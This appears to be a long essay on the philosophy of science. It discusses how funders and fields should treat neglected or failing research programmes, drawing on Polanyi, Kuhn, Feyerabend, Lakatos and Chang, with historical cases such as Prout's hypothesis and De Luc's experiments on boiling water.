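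He had given a more practical reason the year before. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) pointed out that cranks, frauds and bunglers constantly send papers to scientific journals, which would be swamped if editors did not reject claims that seem implausible. Editors cannot do this without sometimes excluding good work.

In the 1963 article, Polanyi also rejected the idea that scientific authority would be harmless if scientists claimed only that their views were probable. He argued that a claim of probability also goes beyond the evidence and is no easier to justify than a claim of certainty. He called the dangers of authority "an unceasing menace to scientific progress" but thought science could not do without authority.

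Polanyi opposed central direction of science. He compared scientists to people doing a jigsaw together, each watching the others and adding a piece whenever they see a chance. He wrote that if one person directed them all, they would achieve no more than that person could alone. The orthodoxy he defended consists of many separate judgements by people with similar training, so his argument does not support a funder choosing one programme for a whole field.

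His reasons are good reasons to be slow to *accept* a theory. In the early 1920s a chemist who knew the physics had decent grounds for thinking Polanyi was wrong, but those grounds didn't make his theory a bad one to pursue. It made sharp predictions that could be tested with ordinary laboratory work on charcoal and gas. Haber and Einstein could have thought the theory probably false and still considered it worth paying a few salaries to find out why its predictions kept succeeding.

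It is hard to say how much chemists lost through the delay. About fifteen years passed between Polanyi's proposal and London's explanation of the force, which required quantum mechanics and so could not have come much earlier. If chemists had adopted the theory in 1916, they would have gained a useful method of calculation without understanding its basis. That might have helped people who worked with porous solids, but the loss was probably modest.

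The case is much weaker as evidence that orthodoxy is *usually* safe, because the theory survived largely by luck, and we rarely hear about good theories that were less lucky. Polanyi later said that he would never have conceived it if he had known more about recent physics. By the time he met the objections, he had done enough work to be confident in his results. He could also make a living from other research, on the structure of fibres and the speed of chemical reactions. The help came from a branch of physics that had been developed for other reasons. If any of these had been missing, Polanyi might never have become a professor or been able to write about his vindication in *Science*.

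### Where the rivals come from

Polanyi was 23 when he began this work, and had trained as a doctor. That fits Kuhn's observation that the inventors of new paradigms are nearly always very young or new to their field. This observation also helps Kuhn answer Feyerabend, who asked in "Consolations for the Specialist" "where do the competing theories come from?" if normal science is as uniform as Kuhn says. Kuhn's best answer would be that newcomers invent them when a crisis makes the field receptive.

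But a rival theory may come too early or too late. Polanyi proposed his theory when the field was not in crisis and had no use for it. A theory invented during a crisis may be too undeveloped to help, whereas the kinetic theory had decades of work behind it when Einstein applied it to Brownian motion.

Feyerabend had raised related objections in his letters to Kuhn. Paul Hoyningen-Huene published two of these letters in 1995 and two more in *More letters by Paul Feyerabend to Thomas S. Kuhn on Proto-Structure* (2006). Chang's *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism* (2024) follows Hoyningen-Huene in dating the letters to 1961 and 1962 and discusses them in detail. Feyerabend and Kuhn agreed that revolutions are valuable. In one objection, Feyerabend argued that we should therefore welcome whatever brings on the crises that lead to revolutions, and that rival theories do this as well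 as normal science does.

Feyerabend sketched a general theory of such crises, with three causes. Scientists may fail to make nature fit the paradigm's categories, which is the cause Kuhn emphasised. They may find that the paradigm contradicts a successful alternative, which may have come from elaborating the paradigm itself or from a quite different view of the world that had been "sleeping for some time". Or the paradigm may be unclear. Feyerabend thought all three causes were present in every crisis, and said he could not find a crisis that came only from scientists' devotion to the dominant theory.

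Mercury's orbit partly supports Kuhn. Normal science revealed the discrepancy, as he would predict, but astronomers then tolerated it for more than half a century. Some suspected another unseen planet, a sensible guess after Neptune. The discrepancy counted heavily against Newton's theory only in 1915, when Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for it. He had developed general relativity largely to resolve the conflict between Newton's gravity and his earlier work on space and time.

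That earlier work, the special theory of relativity, is one of the examples in "Consolations for the Specialist". Feyerabend argues there that nineteenth-century physics contained at least three incompatible paradigms, for mechanics, heat and electromagnetism. Einstein's theory came out of the tension between James Clerk Maxwell's electrodynamics and Newton's mechanics. The discovery that energy comes in discrete quanta also drew on several incompatible theories. Feyerabend credits the progress to a minority with rival ideas and to the experimenters who tested their strange predictions, though most physicists may well have gone on solving small puzzles throughout.

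He probably gives the majority too little credit. The minority could put the theories into conflict only because many people had spent decades making each one precise. But those people did not all work on the same theory, so it is harder to argue that physics advanced because everybody shared a single paradigm.

### Description and recommendation

In 1970 Feyerabend renewed his charge that Kuhn had passed off a recommendation as history, and he could now point to the book's effect on readers. Several social scientists had told him that they now knew how to turn their field into a science by restricting criticism, reducing the number of general theories to one, and keeping students from speculating along other lines. Feyerabend asked whether Kuhn wanted this.

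Gillies considers this Feyerabend's best argument and extends it to the natural sciences. Suppose three theories have about equal evidence, but supporters of the first hold the powerful posts. They ensure that only people who accept that theory get jobs, grants and space in the leading journals. After some years everybody in the field will accept it, and to outsiders this will look like normal science. Kuhn did not want that, but he needs a way to distinguish it from the normal science he admired.

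Feyerabend thought Kuhn could not reply that a proper paradigm wins because of the evidence, since Kuhn had claimed that successive paradigms are often incommensurable, meaning that they share no common standard by which to compare them. Kuhn denied that this followed. His *Reflections on my Critics* (1970), published alongside Feyerabend's essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, argues that logic and observation cannot force a scientist to choose one theory over another, but that there can still be good reasons for the choice. That is plausible, but a funder who sees a field where everyone agrees will still have to ask how the agreement came about.

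Accused of disguising recommendations as descriptions, Kuhn replied that readers should take his remarks as both. He argued that scientists behave in certain ways and that this behaviour serves essential functions, so anyone who wants scientific knowledge to improve should want scientists to keep behaving roughly that way, unless some other behaviour would serve the same functions. This is a respectable way to get from facts to advice, but it depends heavily on there being no such alternative. Kuhn would therefore have to show that a field with several paradigms could not serve the same functions.

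Kuhn came closest to showing this when he replied to the slogan of permanent revolution, which Feyerabend had called the proper battle cry of every empiricist. A revolution overthrows a framework, he argued, so somebody must first develop one. He was right, but it doesn't follow that everyone must work within the same framework.

Kuhn himself valued some disagreement. He pointed out that scientists may all care about accuracy, simplicity and scope and still reach different decisions, because their training and personalities differ. He thought this variety useful because even careful judgement may turn out to be wrong, and asked, "How else could the group as a whole hedge its bets?" In a footnote he considered calculating the probability that each theory is right and assigning a corresponding fraction of the profession to it, but he thought the idea obviously absurd. A later section discusses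 models that philosophers have since built along much the same lines.

Differences in temperament among scientists can protect a field from committing entirely to a wrong theory only when there is more than one theory to pursue. During normal science, which for Kuhn is most of a field's history, there is only one, so these differences offer no such protection.

Feyerabend later had second thoughts about the quarrel. In a passage of his autobiography that Gillies quotes, he admitted that his contrariness had extended to ideas like his own, and that he had criticised Kuhn's manuscript "in a rather old-fashioned way".

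### Do the gains require a monopoly?

Chang thinks both men were partly right. Kuhn described real advantages of working single-mindedly within one paradigm, but each advantage requires agreement only among the people who work together. A group can take its foundations for granted, build its instruments and refine its predictions while another group does the same with a different theory. In Chang's view, Kuhn's normal scientists need "protection and autonomy, not dominance over a whole field of science", so he sees no reason for what he calls "paradigm monopoly", the view that every serious scientist in a field should follow one paradigm.

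His historical example is the long competition between the particle and wave theories of light. The supporters of each theory mostly believed in it exclusively, and each side added a good deal to what physicists knew. Neither theory, in Chang's view, ever quite dominated the field as a Kuhnian paradigm should. Chang also argues that separate groups can avoid the endless disputes that Kuhn associated with immature fields, because they are free to ignore one another. (He thinks it would be better still if they interacted, and a later section takes up that part of his view.)

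If Chang is right, another arrangement would serve the same functions, so the condition Kuhn attached to his argument is not met. In the case of adsorption, a handful of chemists working on Polanyi's theory in the 1920s would hardly have slowed Langmuir's followers down. The two theories turned out to be useful for different things. Kuhn's own picture allows this, because he thought rival paradigms could both last if a field split into separate specialities.

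The argument works less well when resources cannot be divided. If two programmes each need their own large machine, such as a particle accelerator, and there is money for only one, a funder who splits the money equally will get no results from either. Chang acknowledges that somebody has to distribute resources and says that democracies know how to do this, "imperfectly yet reasonably". That may be true, but it doesn't help decide when the smaller programme should get anything.

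However, rival programmes can often share an expensive instrument, so a funder does not always have to choose between them. Astronomers with opposed theories of the same object can use the same telescope, and sometimes the same observations. A funder should therefore ask whether the programmes need *different* equipment, which is less common than needing expensive equipment.

Researchers can also be hard to divide. A programme may need a minimum number of them to train students and check its own results, so splitting a small field in two may leave both halves below that number. A later section presents a formal model of such thresholds. Even above the threshold, a split field has fewer people able to spot a mistake in any given piece of work. Clairaut's error mattered little partly because so many capable astronomers were working with the same equations.

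Chang's arrangement allows every group to believe that its rivals are wasting their time, as long as none can suppress the others. But grant committees and journals usually recruit referees from within the field, and most of the field will belong to the largest group. Those referees may honestly mark down every application from a programme they think mistaken, much as Haber and Einstein honestly thought Polanyi was mistaken. So for the smaller group to survive, someone will probably have to be able to spend part of the budget without the leading group's approval.

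## When to give up on a failing programme: Lakatos and Prout's hypothesis

Anyone who funds an unpopular programme also has to decide when to stop. Feyerabend's principle of tenacity does not help, because it sets no limit on how long scientists may keep a struggling theory. His friend Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, wanted standards that would separate good programmes from bad ones without ending the good ones early. He developed these standards in two essays, from 1970 and 1971, which appear in his posthumous collection *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978).

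### How a research programme develops

Lakatos thought it was a mistake to judge theories one at a time. Scientists constantly revise their theories, but the research programme lasts, as a series of theories built on the same few assumptions. He called these assumptions the hard core. In Newton's programme they were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The rest is a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, such as how the atmosphere bends light or how many planets there are. When an observation contradicts the theory, scientists change something in the belt and leave the core alone, as Le Verrier did when he explained Uranus's departures from its predicted orbit by proposing another planet.

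A programme also includes a rough plan for improving its models, which Lakatos called the positive heuristic. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, moving round a fixed sun. His own third law ruled this out, since the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both move round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with solid balls, and only later let the planets pull on one another. Newton must have known that the early models were false, so showing that they disagreed with the data could not have damaged the programme. Lakatos thought every programme faces contrary evidence from beginning to end. If so, we can't identify the bad programmes by asking which have been refuted.

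Lakatos judged a programme by whether its supporters predict new facts. It is progressive as long as they keep doing so with some success. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return, and it did in 1758. A programme is degenerating when its supporters only explain facts after somebody else has found them, or patch the theory in ways its basic ideas do not suggest. Niels Bohr's early quantum theory of the atom reached this stage in the 1920s. Its formula for the light from two-atom molecules contained the term m², where m is a whole number. The formula did not fit the data, so Bohr's followers changed m² to m(m+1), which did fit, but they had no other reason for the change.

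It can be hard to say what counts as new. Lakatos at first required that nobody had known the fact beforehand, so Einstein would have earned no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he later accepted an amendment by his colleague Elie Zahar. Under this amendment, a known fact can also count if no rival programme predicts it and nobody designed the hard core to explain it.

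Lakatos held that scientists may eliminate a research programme when a rival progressively explains more. By "eliminate" he meant stop working on it, so his standards concern what to pursue as well as what to believe. He also agreed with Feyerabend, against Kuhn, that a field should have competing programmes. He regarded Kuhn's "normal science" as a programme that had achieved a monopoly, and he thought such monopolies were rare and bad for progress.

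### Patience with the young and the old

Lakatos argues for sheltering a young programme from an established rival, partly because its first models may describe only idealised cases and its supporters may need decades of theoretical work before they can predict anything new. Kinetic theorists, for example, lagged behind the older science of heat for most of the time before 1905. Lakatos therefore proposes that scientists should not abandon a young programme merely because it has yet to catch up, if it would count as progressive were there no established rival.

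This is a useful test for a funder. It prevents the established programme from winning just because its supporters made the easy discoveries first. But it protects a new programme only if that programme already explains something, and Lakatos says it should be sheltered "for a while" without saying how long.

Lakatos was nearly as patient with programmes in decline. A defeated programme can come back if its supporters produce a new version and confirm some of its new predictions. He once believed that programmes reach a natural saturation point, but gave this up because he saw no way to predict the limits of human imagination. He also thought it useful for some people to stay with an old programme until they have got all they can from it, since a new programme then has more to explain.

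Lakatos therefore thought it rational for scientists to stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as they admitted how badly it had done and how risky it was to continue. He wanted the track records of both programmes to be public.

### Prout's hypothesis

Lakatos's best example of a comeback began in 1815, when William Prout, a physician, anonymously published a paper on atomic weights. An element's atomic weight is roughly how heavy its atoms are compared with hydrogen's. Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements were whole numbers, which would make sense if every atom were made of hydrogen atoms.

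Many elements fit Prout's hypothesis well. The atomic weight of carbon is very close to 12, nitrogen to 14 and sodium to 23. But chemists kept getting about 35.5 for chlorine, and fractional values for several other elements. Prout's supporters replied that the samples must be impure, and set out to improve the methods of purification. They overturned one accepted method after another, but the fractions remained.

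By 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas had had enough, and declared the hypothesis to be without foundation. Jean Charles de Marignac answered that Stas's experiments were excellent but that the methods might still contain some common flaw. James Clerk Maxwell took Stas's side. He argued in 1871 that if some hydrogen molecules were heavier than others, chemists would be able to separate them, and they could not. (Hydrogen does have a heavier form, but it is far too rare for anyone to have noticed it then.)

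In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were only averages. He was right, but the theories he built on this idea failed. He and nearly everyone else still assumed that two different pure elements must be separable by chemical means. Ernest Rutherford, Frederick Soddy and their colleagues gave up this assumption after 1910, as a result of their work on radioactivity. They found that atoms can behave identically in chemical reactions and still differ in mass. Soddy called such atoms isotopes. Natural chlorine contains about three atoms of mass 35 for every one of mass 37, and

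(3 × 35 + 37) / 4 = 35.5.

Soddy compared the careful measurements of the previous century to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

Prout was right that atoms are built from common units, one of which is the hydrogen nucleus, the proton. He was wrong that the atomic weights of natural elements are all whole-number multiples of hydrogen's, since many elements are mixtures of isotopes. Atoms are also not made only of hydrogen, because nearly all nuclei contain neutrons, which weigh about the same as protons. Even for a single isotope, the whole numbers are only approximate. A helium atom weighs about 0.7 per cent less than four hydrogen atoms, because particles lose some mass as energy when they bind together.

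### Could anyone have justified the wait?

Lakatos says there was never any rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme. In an earlier version of his theory, *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968), he made a more limited point, using the hypothesis's fall and revival to show that refutation alone is not sufficient reason to drop a theory. The results that refute a theory depend on other theories, which may themselves be wrong. The chlorine measurements were accurate, but chemists were mistaken about what they were measuring.

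The limited point is convincing, but the stronger one is easier to believe today than it would have been in 1860. A sympathetic funder then could have argued that so many elements were unlikely to have near-whole atomic weights by coincidence. Chemists also needed accurate atomic weights whether or not Prout was right, and Prout himself had written that even a refutation might bring new facts to light. These were good reasons for paying for the next few years of measurement, but not for promising support until 1910. Nobody in 1860 knew about radioactivity, and without it Prout's supporters would probably have gone on purifying chlorine to no effect.

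Lakatos also makes the programme look more orderly than it was. In his main text, Prout knows about the anomalies and blames impure samples. In a footnote, Lakatos admits that Prout denied there were any anomalies and gave chlorine's weight as exactly 36. Historians complained about this way of writing. Schindler, in *Beyond footnotes*, thinks that Lakatos's bad reputation is largely undeserved, and that he aimed to explain as much of the actual history as possible as rational, without claiming that all of it was. That may be a reasonable aim for a philosopher, but Lakatos concedes that we can often tell what a programme consisted of only with hindsight, and a funder in 1820 would have had no tidy programme to assess.

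It is also doubtful that a century of active support contributed much. Physicists working on something else took the decisive step. They needed to know about Prout's idea, but a sentence in a textbook would have been enough.

### What Lakatos told journals and foundations

In "History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions" (1971), Lakatos tolerates people who stick to a degenerating programme, but says they can mostly do so only in private. He thinks editors should refuse their papers, which will generally contain either restatements of their position or verbal adjustments to absorb the counter-evidence. He continues, "Research foundations, too, should refuse money." In a footnote, he adds that such decisions will be open to dispute and require common sense, and that there must be some possibility of appeal.

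Permission to continue an experimental programme is of little use without funding, because a chemist who needs a laboratory cannot work in private, as a salaried theorist might.

Prout's programme might well have failed this test. By the late 1880s its supporters had been blaming impurities for some seventy years, and Crookes's attempt to do better had led to no new facts. A foundation that applied Lakatos's advice then could easily have cut off a programme that he thought nobody ever had good reason to eliminate.

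### The time-limit objection

Feyerabend had already argued in "Consolations for the Specialist" that Lakatos's standards have practical force only if they come with a time limit, because what looks like decline may be the start of a much longer period of advance. Without a limit, the standards are "verbal ornaments", since a scientist who is told that a programme is degenerating can always answer that it needs more time. But any particular limit would be arbitrary and might end a programme just before it recovers.

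In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active encouragement, assessed two programmes that tried to explain why some groups score higher than others on intelligence tests. He judged the environmental programme to be degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later James Flynn published evidence from fourteen countries that scores had risen greatly from one generation to the next. Inheritance could hardly explain the rise, because the later generations were the children and grandchildren of the earlier ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this put the supposedly degenerate programme in the lead. If a foundation had responded to Urbach's paper by giving the environmental programme ten more years, its funding would have ended in 1984, three years before Flynn's evidence appeared.

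Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraisal with advice. His standards are for judging how a programme is doing at present, and scientists must decide for themselves what to do about it. This position is coherent, but Lakatos departs from it in the same note when he tells editors and foundations what to do. He could withdraw this advice, but then funders could not rely on his standards to decide what to do. If he keeps it, he has to explain why a foundation should refuse money to a programme that may be about to recover.

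Lakatos had planned to answer Feyerabend at length, but he died in 1974. His surviving letters contain entertaining threats to demolish his friend but no developed counter-argument. Alan Musgrave, who had been close to the dispute, tried to answer on his behalf in 1976. Musgrave also co-wrote the encyclopedia entry, which still describes the matter as an open problem.

One possible defence applies the standards to a whole field instead of to each scientist or grant. A field can put most of its people on progressive programmes and leave a few on the others, so a bad record reduces a programme's share without closing it. This greatly weakens Feyerabend's dilemma, because nobody has to pick a date for abandoning a programme. But a share can shrink until it no longer pays for a working group, and the funder then faces the same decision.

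The demand for honesty may be the most useful part of Lakatos's view in practice. A funder can ask every programme, including the leading one, to list its predictions and how they turned out. Such a list takes little work to produce and makes a long run of failures harder to hide, though the funder must still judge when to stop.

### The cost of stopping

Feyerabend's objection shows that a programme's record alone is not enough to decide when to give it up. A funder also has to consider how much harm a wrong decision would do. Closing a programme by mistake does less harm if people can easily start it again.

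A simple calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Let c be the yearly cost of keeping a small group going, and R the cost of rebuilding it after closure, including the harm done by the delay. Let p be the chance, in any given year, that something happens to make the programme worth expanding. The average wait is then 1/p years, so keeping the group until it is needed costs about c/p. This is cheaper than rebuilding it if

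c < pR.

Suppose the group costs £200,000 a year and would cost £5 million to rebuild. It is worth keeping if p is above 4 per cent. The calculation treats p as constant and assumes that the group produces nothing useful while it waits. If it does produce something, as Prout's followers did when they improved the atomic weights, the funder should subtract the value of that work from c.

A programme's record affects this calculation mainly through p. The funder may close a programme with fairly good prospects because R is small, or keep one with worse prospects because R is large. For Prout's hypothesis R was tiny, since any chemist could take up the idea again after reading a page about it. R would be much larger for a programme built on a delicate technique that only a few people have mastered.

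Two programmes with equally poor records can also have very different prospects. One may still have promising experiments that it has not had the money to try, while the other may have tried everything its researchers can think of and be waiting for an instrument or a theory from elsewhere. Prout's followers were in the second position by the 1880s, and Polanyi was in much the same position before London explained the forces between atoms. More money would probably not have brought either of them the answer sooner. A funder might pay only for the few people in such a programme who would recognise the missing instrument or theory if somebody else found it.

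## Chang's active normative pluralism and the recovery of forgotten experiments

Lakatos would let people stay with a failing programme, mostly at their own expense. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, thinks a field should look after its neglected programmes, and he has revived some forgotten experiments in the laboratory himself. He calls his view active normative epistemic pluralism and sets it out in the last chapter of *Is Water H₂O?* (2012).

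### What the name means

Chang wants every field to have several systems of practice. A system of practice is a coherent set of scientific activities pursued for certain aims. It includes theories and ways of measuring, classifying and explaining things. *Water* (Chang, 2012), a lecture that summarises the book, compares these systems to Kuhn's paradigms, except that several can flourish side by side while a science is in its normal state.

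Chang's view is normative because it says how science ought to be. *The Tory Interpretation of History* (Gordin 2014), a review of Chang's book, quotes his opinion that a field with a single system is "quite likely not healthy" and may need reform. The view is also epistemic, which means that it argues from how people gain knowledge. Some pluralists argue from the nature of the world instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Nancy Cartwright, who thinks the world is "dappled", with orderly systems in some places and unruly ones in others. Chang's argument would work even in a perfectly orderly world, because it depends on human limits. He thinks we are unlikely ever to find one system that meets all our needs.

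Chang's pluralism differs from Mill's in being active. Chang wants people to cultivate "the 99 neglected flowers", not just say that a hundred should bloom. He accepts that this puts a burden on anyone who claims that a field abandoned a system too early. If the system still had potential, somebody should recover it and develop it further.

### Five ways of doing chemistry

Chang distinguishes two kinds of pluralism. Tolerant pluralism means letting several systems exist so that society gets the benefits of each. Interactive pluralism means also seeking the benefits that arise when the systems affect one another. His best example of both is the long disagreement over the formula for water.

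Early nineteenth-century chemists knew that water contains about eight times as much oxygen as hydrogen by weight. If a water molecule has one atom of each, an oxygen atom must weigh about eight times as much as a hydrogen atom. If it has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, the oxygen atom must weigh about sixteen times as much. Chemists could determine neither the formula nor the atomic weights without the other. John Dalton got around this problem by assuming the simplest combination, HO.

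Amedeo Avogadro used volumes instead. Two litres of hydrogen and one of oxygen make two litres of steam. If equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of particles, each oxygen particle has to supply two particles of steam, so it must split in half. Avogadro concluded that the particles of both gases were pairs of atoms, which in modern notation gives

2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O.

Most chemists thought this arbitrary. They asked why two identical atoms should stick together and why, if two could, three or more could not. The idea looked especially bad to anyone who believed that opposite electric charges hold atoms together. For decades chemists used different formulas. For example, Leopold Gmelin wrote water as HO, Jacob Berzelius as H₂O and Charles Gerhardt as H₄O₂.

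Chang finds five systems of practice in this period. Some chemists worked only with combining weights and avoided speculating about what atoms were like. Others explained reactions by electrical attraction. Avogadro's followers used weights and gas volumes to find the real properties of atoms and molecules. A fourth group classified organic substances by which parts of their molecules could be replaced, and a fifth tried to work out how the atoms were arranged in space.

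Chang's first reason for tolerating several systems is insurance against the unpredictable. In 1820 nobody could have known that organic chemistry would supply decisive evidence about water decades later. His second reason is that one system can make up for the limits of another. Chemists who worked only with weights had reliable analyses but could not explain why atoms combine. The electrical theory offered an explanation, but it made it hard to believe in molecules of two identical atoms. His third reason is that people can benefit from having several ways to meet the same aim. Chemists could estimate atomic weights from combining weights or from the densities of gases, and when the two methods gave different results, they knew that they had assumed something false.

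Interactions between the systems brought further benefits, which Chang calls integration, co-optation and competition. Chemists integrated the systems when they agreed on H₂O. Alexander Williamson had argued that alcohol is water with one hydrogen atom replaced by ethyl, a group of carbon and hydrogen atoms, and that ether is water with both replaced. If so, a water molecule must contain two hydrogen atoms, as Avogadro had inferred from gases.

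Co-optation means taking something from another system for one's own purposes. Lavoisier learned from Joseph Priestley how to make oxygen, and from Priestley and Henry Cavendish how to explode it with hydrogen to make water. Both men were phlogistonists, and Lavoisier used their methods to attack the phlogiston theory.

Competition between Priestley and Lavoisier exposed a fact that one of them had missed. Priestley heated a calx, the crumbly substance left when a metal rusts or burns, in what we now call hydrogen. The calx turned back into metal, and he concluded that it had absorbed phlogiston from the gas. Lavoisier replied that the hydrogen had combined with oxygen from the calx, so the experiment should also have produced water. It had produced a little, which Priestley had not noticed. Priestley then revised his account to say that the calx gave out water as it took in phlogiston.

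These examples are a good reason to let rival systems continue while the evidence is unclear. They are less helpful for deciding what to do once a field has reached agreement, because all five systems had able supporters who needed no special protection. The disagreement also left chemists using different formulas for the same substance, which they found so inconvenient that they held an international congress at Karlsruhe in 1860 to try to agree on formulas.

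### Complementary science

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Chang had already proposed that historians and philosophers take up scientific questions that specialists have dropped or neglected. He called this complementary science because it adds to specialist science without disputing that specialists are right to work as they do.

Chang (2020), in *Presentist History for Pluralist Science*, gives two reasons why specialists neglect worthwhile questions. They have to take some things for granted in order to study others, so they discourage questions that would cast doubt on their tools. For example, a physicist who relies on a thermometer cannot keep questioning the theory behind it. Specialists also have limited time and money, so they leave aside whatever seems unimportant or unlikely to be solved. Chang thinks both are reasonable, but that they still lead to lost knowledge.

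Complementary scientists can do three things about this. They can study the evidence behind accepted beliefs, such as the reasons Copernicus's followers had for thinking that the earth moves. They can recover facts and ideas that scientists have forgotten. They can extend what they recover by trying the next experiment it suggests. Chang admits that many people will find it implausible that historians could add to science, and says only actual successes can show otherwise.

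### The boiling point of water

Chang's best-known attempt to recover forgotten experiments began with an old thermometer made by George Adams, instrument-maker to King George III. It has two boiling points marked on it: water "begins to boyle" at about 204°F and "boyles vehemently" at 212°F, the modern boiling point (100°C). In *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, Chang (2007) reports that eighteenth-century scientists were so unsure about the boiling point that the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 to recommend fixed points for thermometers.

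One member, the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc, had already spent years on the problem. *De Luc's work on boiling*, a supplement to Chang's account, describes his experiments. De Luc reasoned that steam bubbles form in the thin layer of water touching the hot vessel, and that this layer must be hotter than the rest. He wanted to know its temperature, but it was too thin to hold a thermometer. When he heated a metal vessel of water in an oil bath, the middle of the water reached 100°C only once the oil was at 150°C or more, so the layer's temperature had to be between the two. He then let small drops of water into hot oil and used the temperature at which they exploded to estimate that the layer was at about 112°C.

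To check this, De Luc tried to heat a whole flask of water to the layer's temperature. He used a flask with a long neck about a centimetre wide, so that little heat would escape from the surface, and warmed it slowly in oil. The water boiled unusually, giving off occasional huge bubbles, some violent enough to throw water out of the flask, while its temperature varied between 100°C and just over 103°C.

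De Luc suspected that air dissolved in the water was making it boil too early, since water can evaporate into small air bubbles before it is hot enough to form bubbles of its own. He removed some of the air by boiling the water, sealing it in a tube and letting it cool. Shaking the tube released more. But putting in a thermometer let air back in, so he had to seal the thermometer inside and start again. He shook the flask for four weeks, putting it down only to sleep, go into town on business or do anything that needed both hands. Under normal atmospheric pressure, the water reached 112.2°C before it exploded into steam.

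Nineteenth-century scientists took this further. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 100°C in a metal vessel but at 101.2°C in a glass one. François Marcet got above 105°C by treating the glass with hot sulphuric acid, and in 1869 Georg Krebs reached an estimated 200°C.

Chang had studied physics without hearing of any of this, and wondered whether the old reports were mistakes. He tested them in the chemistry department of University College London in 2004 and 2007. Boiling temperatures differed by as much as 3°C from one kind of vessel to another. Water heated slowly, as De Luc had done, reached 103 or 104°C. When Chang removed the air by a quicker method than De Luc's, the water reached 108 or 109°C before exploding. He used modern equipment because he wanted to find out whether the effects were real, and copying De Luc's apparatus would not have improved the test.

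Physics can explain a good deal of this. The surface of a bubble pulls inwards, so the steam inside has to push back harder than the atmosphere does. For a bubble of radius r in a liquid with surface tension σ, the extra pressure is

Δp = 2σ/r.

The steam in a bubble with a radius of a hundredth of a millimetre needs a pressure about 12 per cent above atmospheric, which it reaches at about 103°C. If the radius is a quarter of that, the water must be at about 111°C. A scratched surface or a little trapped air gives steam a larger space to start in, so the water boils sooner. In very smooth glass, or without air, steam has few such places to start, and the water keeps getting hotter.

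### Forgotten by whom?

During his experiments, Chang learned from two chemists that engineers already had a theory of these effects, supported by many measurements. Laboratory chemists also knew about the problem in practice, since they routinely add small chips to a liquid to make it boil smoothly. Chang therefore recovered this knowledge for physics teachers and the general public, many of whom believed that pure water always boils at 100°C under normal pressure. He did not discover anything new about boiling, except perhaps in small details.

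The case gives some reason to trust the written record. Chang confirmed experiments more than two centuries old with De Luc's book, borrowed laboratory space and a modest grant. In the previous section's calculation, R was small, and it would have been unwise to fund De Luc's programme for two centuries to avoid it. But Chang looked up the old reports only because he was already studying the history of thermometers. The engineers had kept the subject going because anyone who designs a boiler has to know how steam forms. A question is less likely to be lost if several professions need the answer, even if none of them is trying to preserve the question.

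Chang has also revived an experiment in which cold seems to travel. Around 1790 Marc-Auguste Pictet, another Genevan, set up two concave metal mirrors facing each other, about three metres apart. He put a thermometer at the focus of one mirror and a flask of snow at the focus of the other. The thermometer reading fell at once, and it fell further when he poured acid on the snow to make it colder.

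It looked as though the mirrors had reflected rays of cold. Pictet's colleague Pierre Prévost explained the result without such rays. He proposed that every object constantly gives off heat rays, and that warmer objects give off more. The thermometer normally receives as much heat from the room as it loses. With the mirrors in place, many of the rays that reach it come from the snow instead of the warm walls, so it loses more heat than it receives. A perfectly black surface gives off about 418 watts per square metre at 20°C, but only about 315 at 0°C.

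Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, thought that cold objects give off "frigorific rays", which cool warmer objects just as the rays of hot objects warm colder ones. Chang mentions this among the discarded ideas he was astonished to find so reasonable.

Physicists who later repeated Pictet's experiment reported that it surprised most of their colleagues, but standard theory explains the result completely, and has done so in outline since Prévost. Chang recovered an unfamiliar phenomenon and a coherent way of thinking about it. He has suggested how to extend Rumford's work, but by 2011 he had not been able to do the experiments. Until someone finds a measurement for which the two theories predict different results, there is little reason to fund work on frigorific rays, although Pictet's experiment is well worth showing to students.

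Chang has had more success recovering forgotten experiments than extending them to new findings. His claims to have found new facts come mostly from his work on early batteries. While passing a current through salt water, he found that a gold wire dissolved at between roughly 2 and 3.5 volts. This was new to him, but refiners have used the same basic effect to purify gold in chloride solutions since the nineteenth century. He reported in 2020 that he had not yet persuaded many electrochemists to take seriously the questions his experiments raised.

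### Did chemists give up phlogiston too early?

Chang's boldest claim is that phlogiston was "killed prematurely". He argues that phlogiston chemistry was a coherent system, based on laboratory work, and that chemists had no conclusive reason to eliminate it. Metals gain weight when they turn into calx, which seems odd if they are losing phlogiston, but Priestley and Richard Kirwan replied that the metals take up water at the same time. Lavoisier's system also had faults, such as the claim that oxygen makes acids acidic. If both systems had survived, chemists might have kept asking why metals are alike. According to Gordin, Chang also thinks phlogiston could have led them towards ideas like the electron and chemical energy, since loosely held electrons give metals their shared properties.

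Several historians and philosophers disagreed. Martin Kusch, in "Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution" (2015), argued that chemists at the time had overwhelmingly good reasons to prefer Lavoisier, and that Chang had reduced a complicated debate to a contest between two systems. Ursula Klein, in "A Revolution that Never Happened" (2015), argued that the two sides agreed about most substances and how to analyse them. If so, phlogiston chemistry was less of a separate system to save. Geoffrey Blumenthal and James Ladyman, in two articles (2017 and 2018), traced the problems that arose within phlogiston theories between 1766 and 1791. They argued that phlogistonists had ended up with many conflicting theories, and that it was rational to choose Lavoisier's.

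Chang answered Kusch and Klein in "The Chemical Revolution Revisited" (2015). He agreed with Klein that Lavoisier had not drastically changed chemists' view of which substances exist, but still held that the two sides had different methods and standards. He argued against Kusch that Lavoisier's victory was slow and incomplete. He also repeated that it would have been better to keep phlogiston alongside oxygen.

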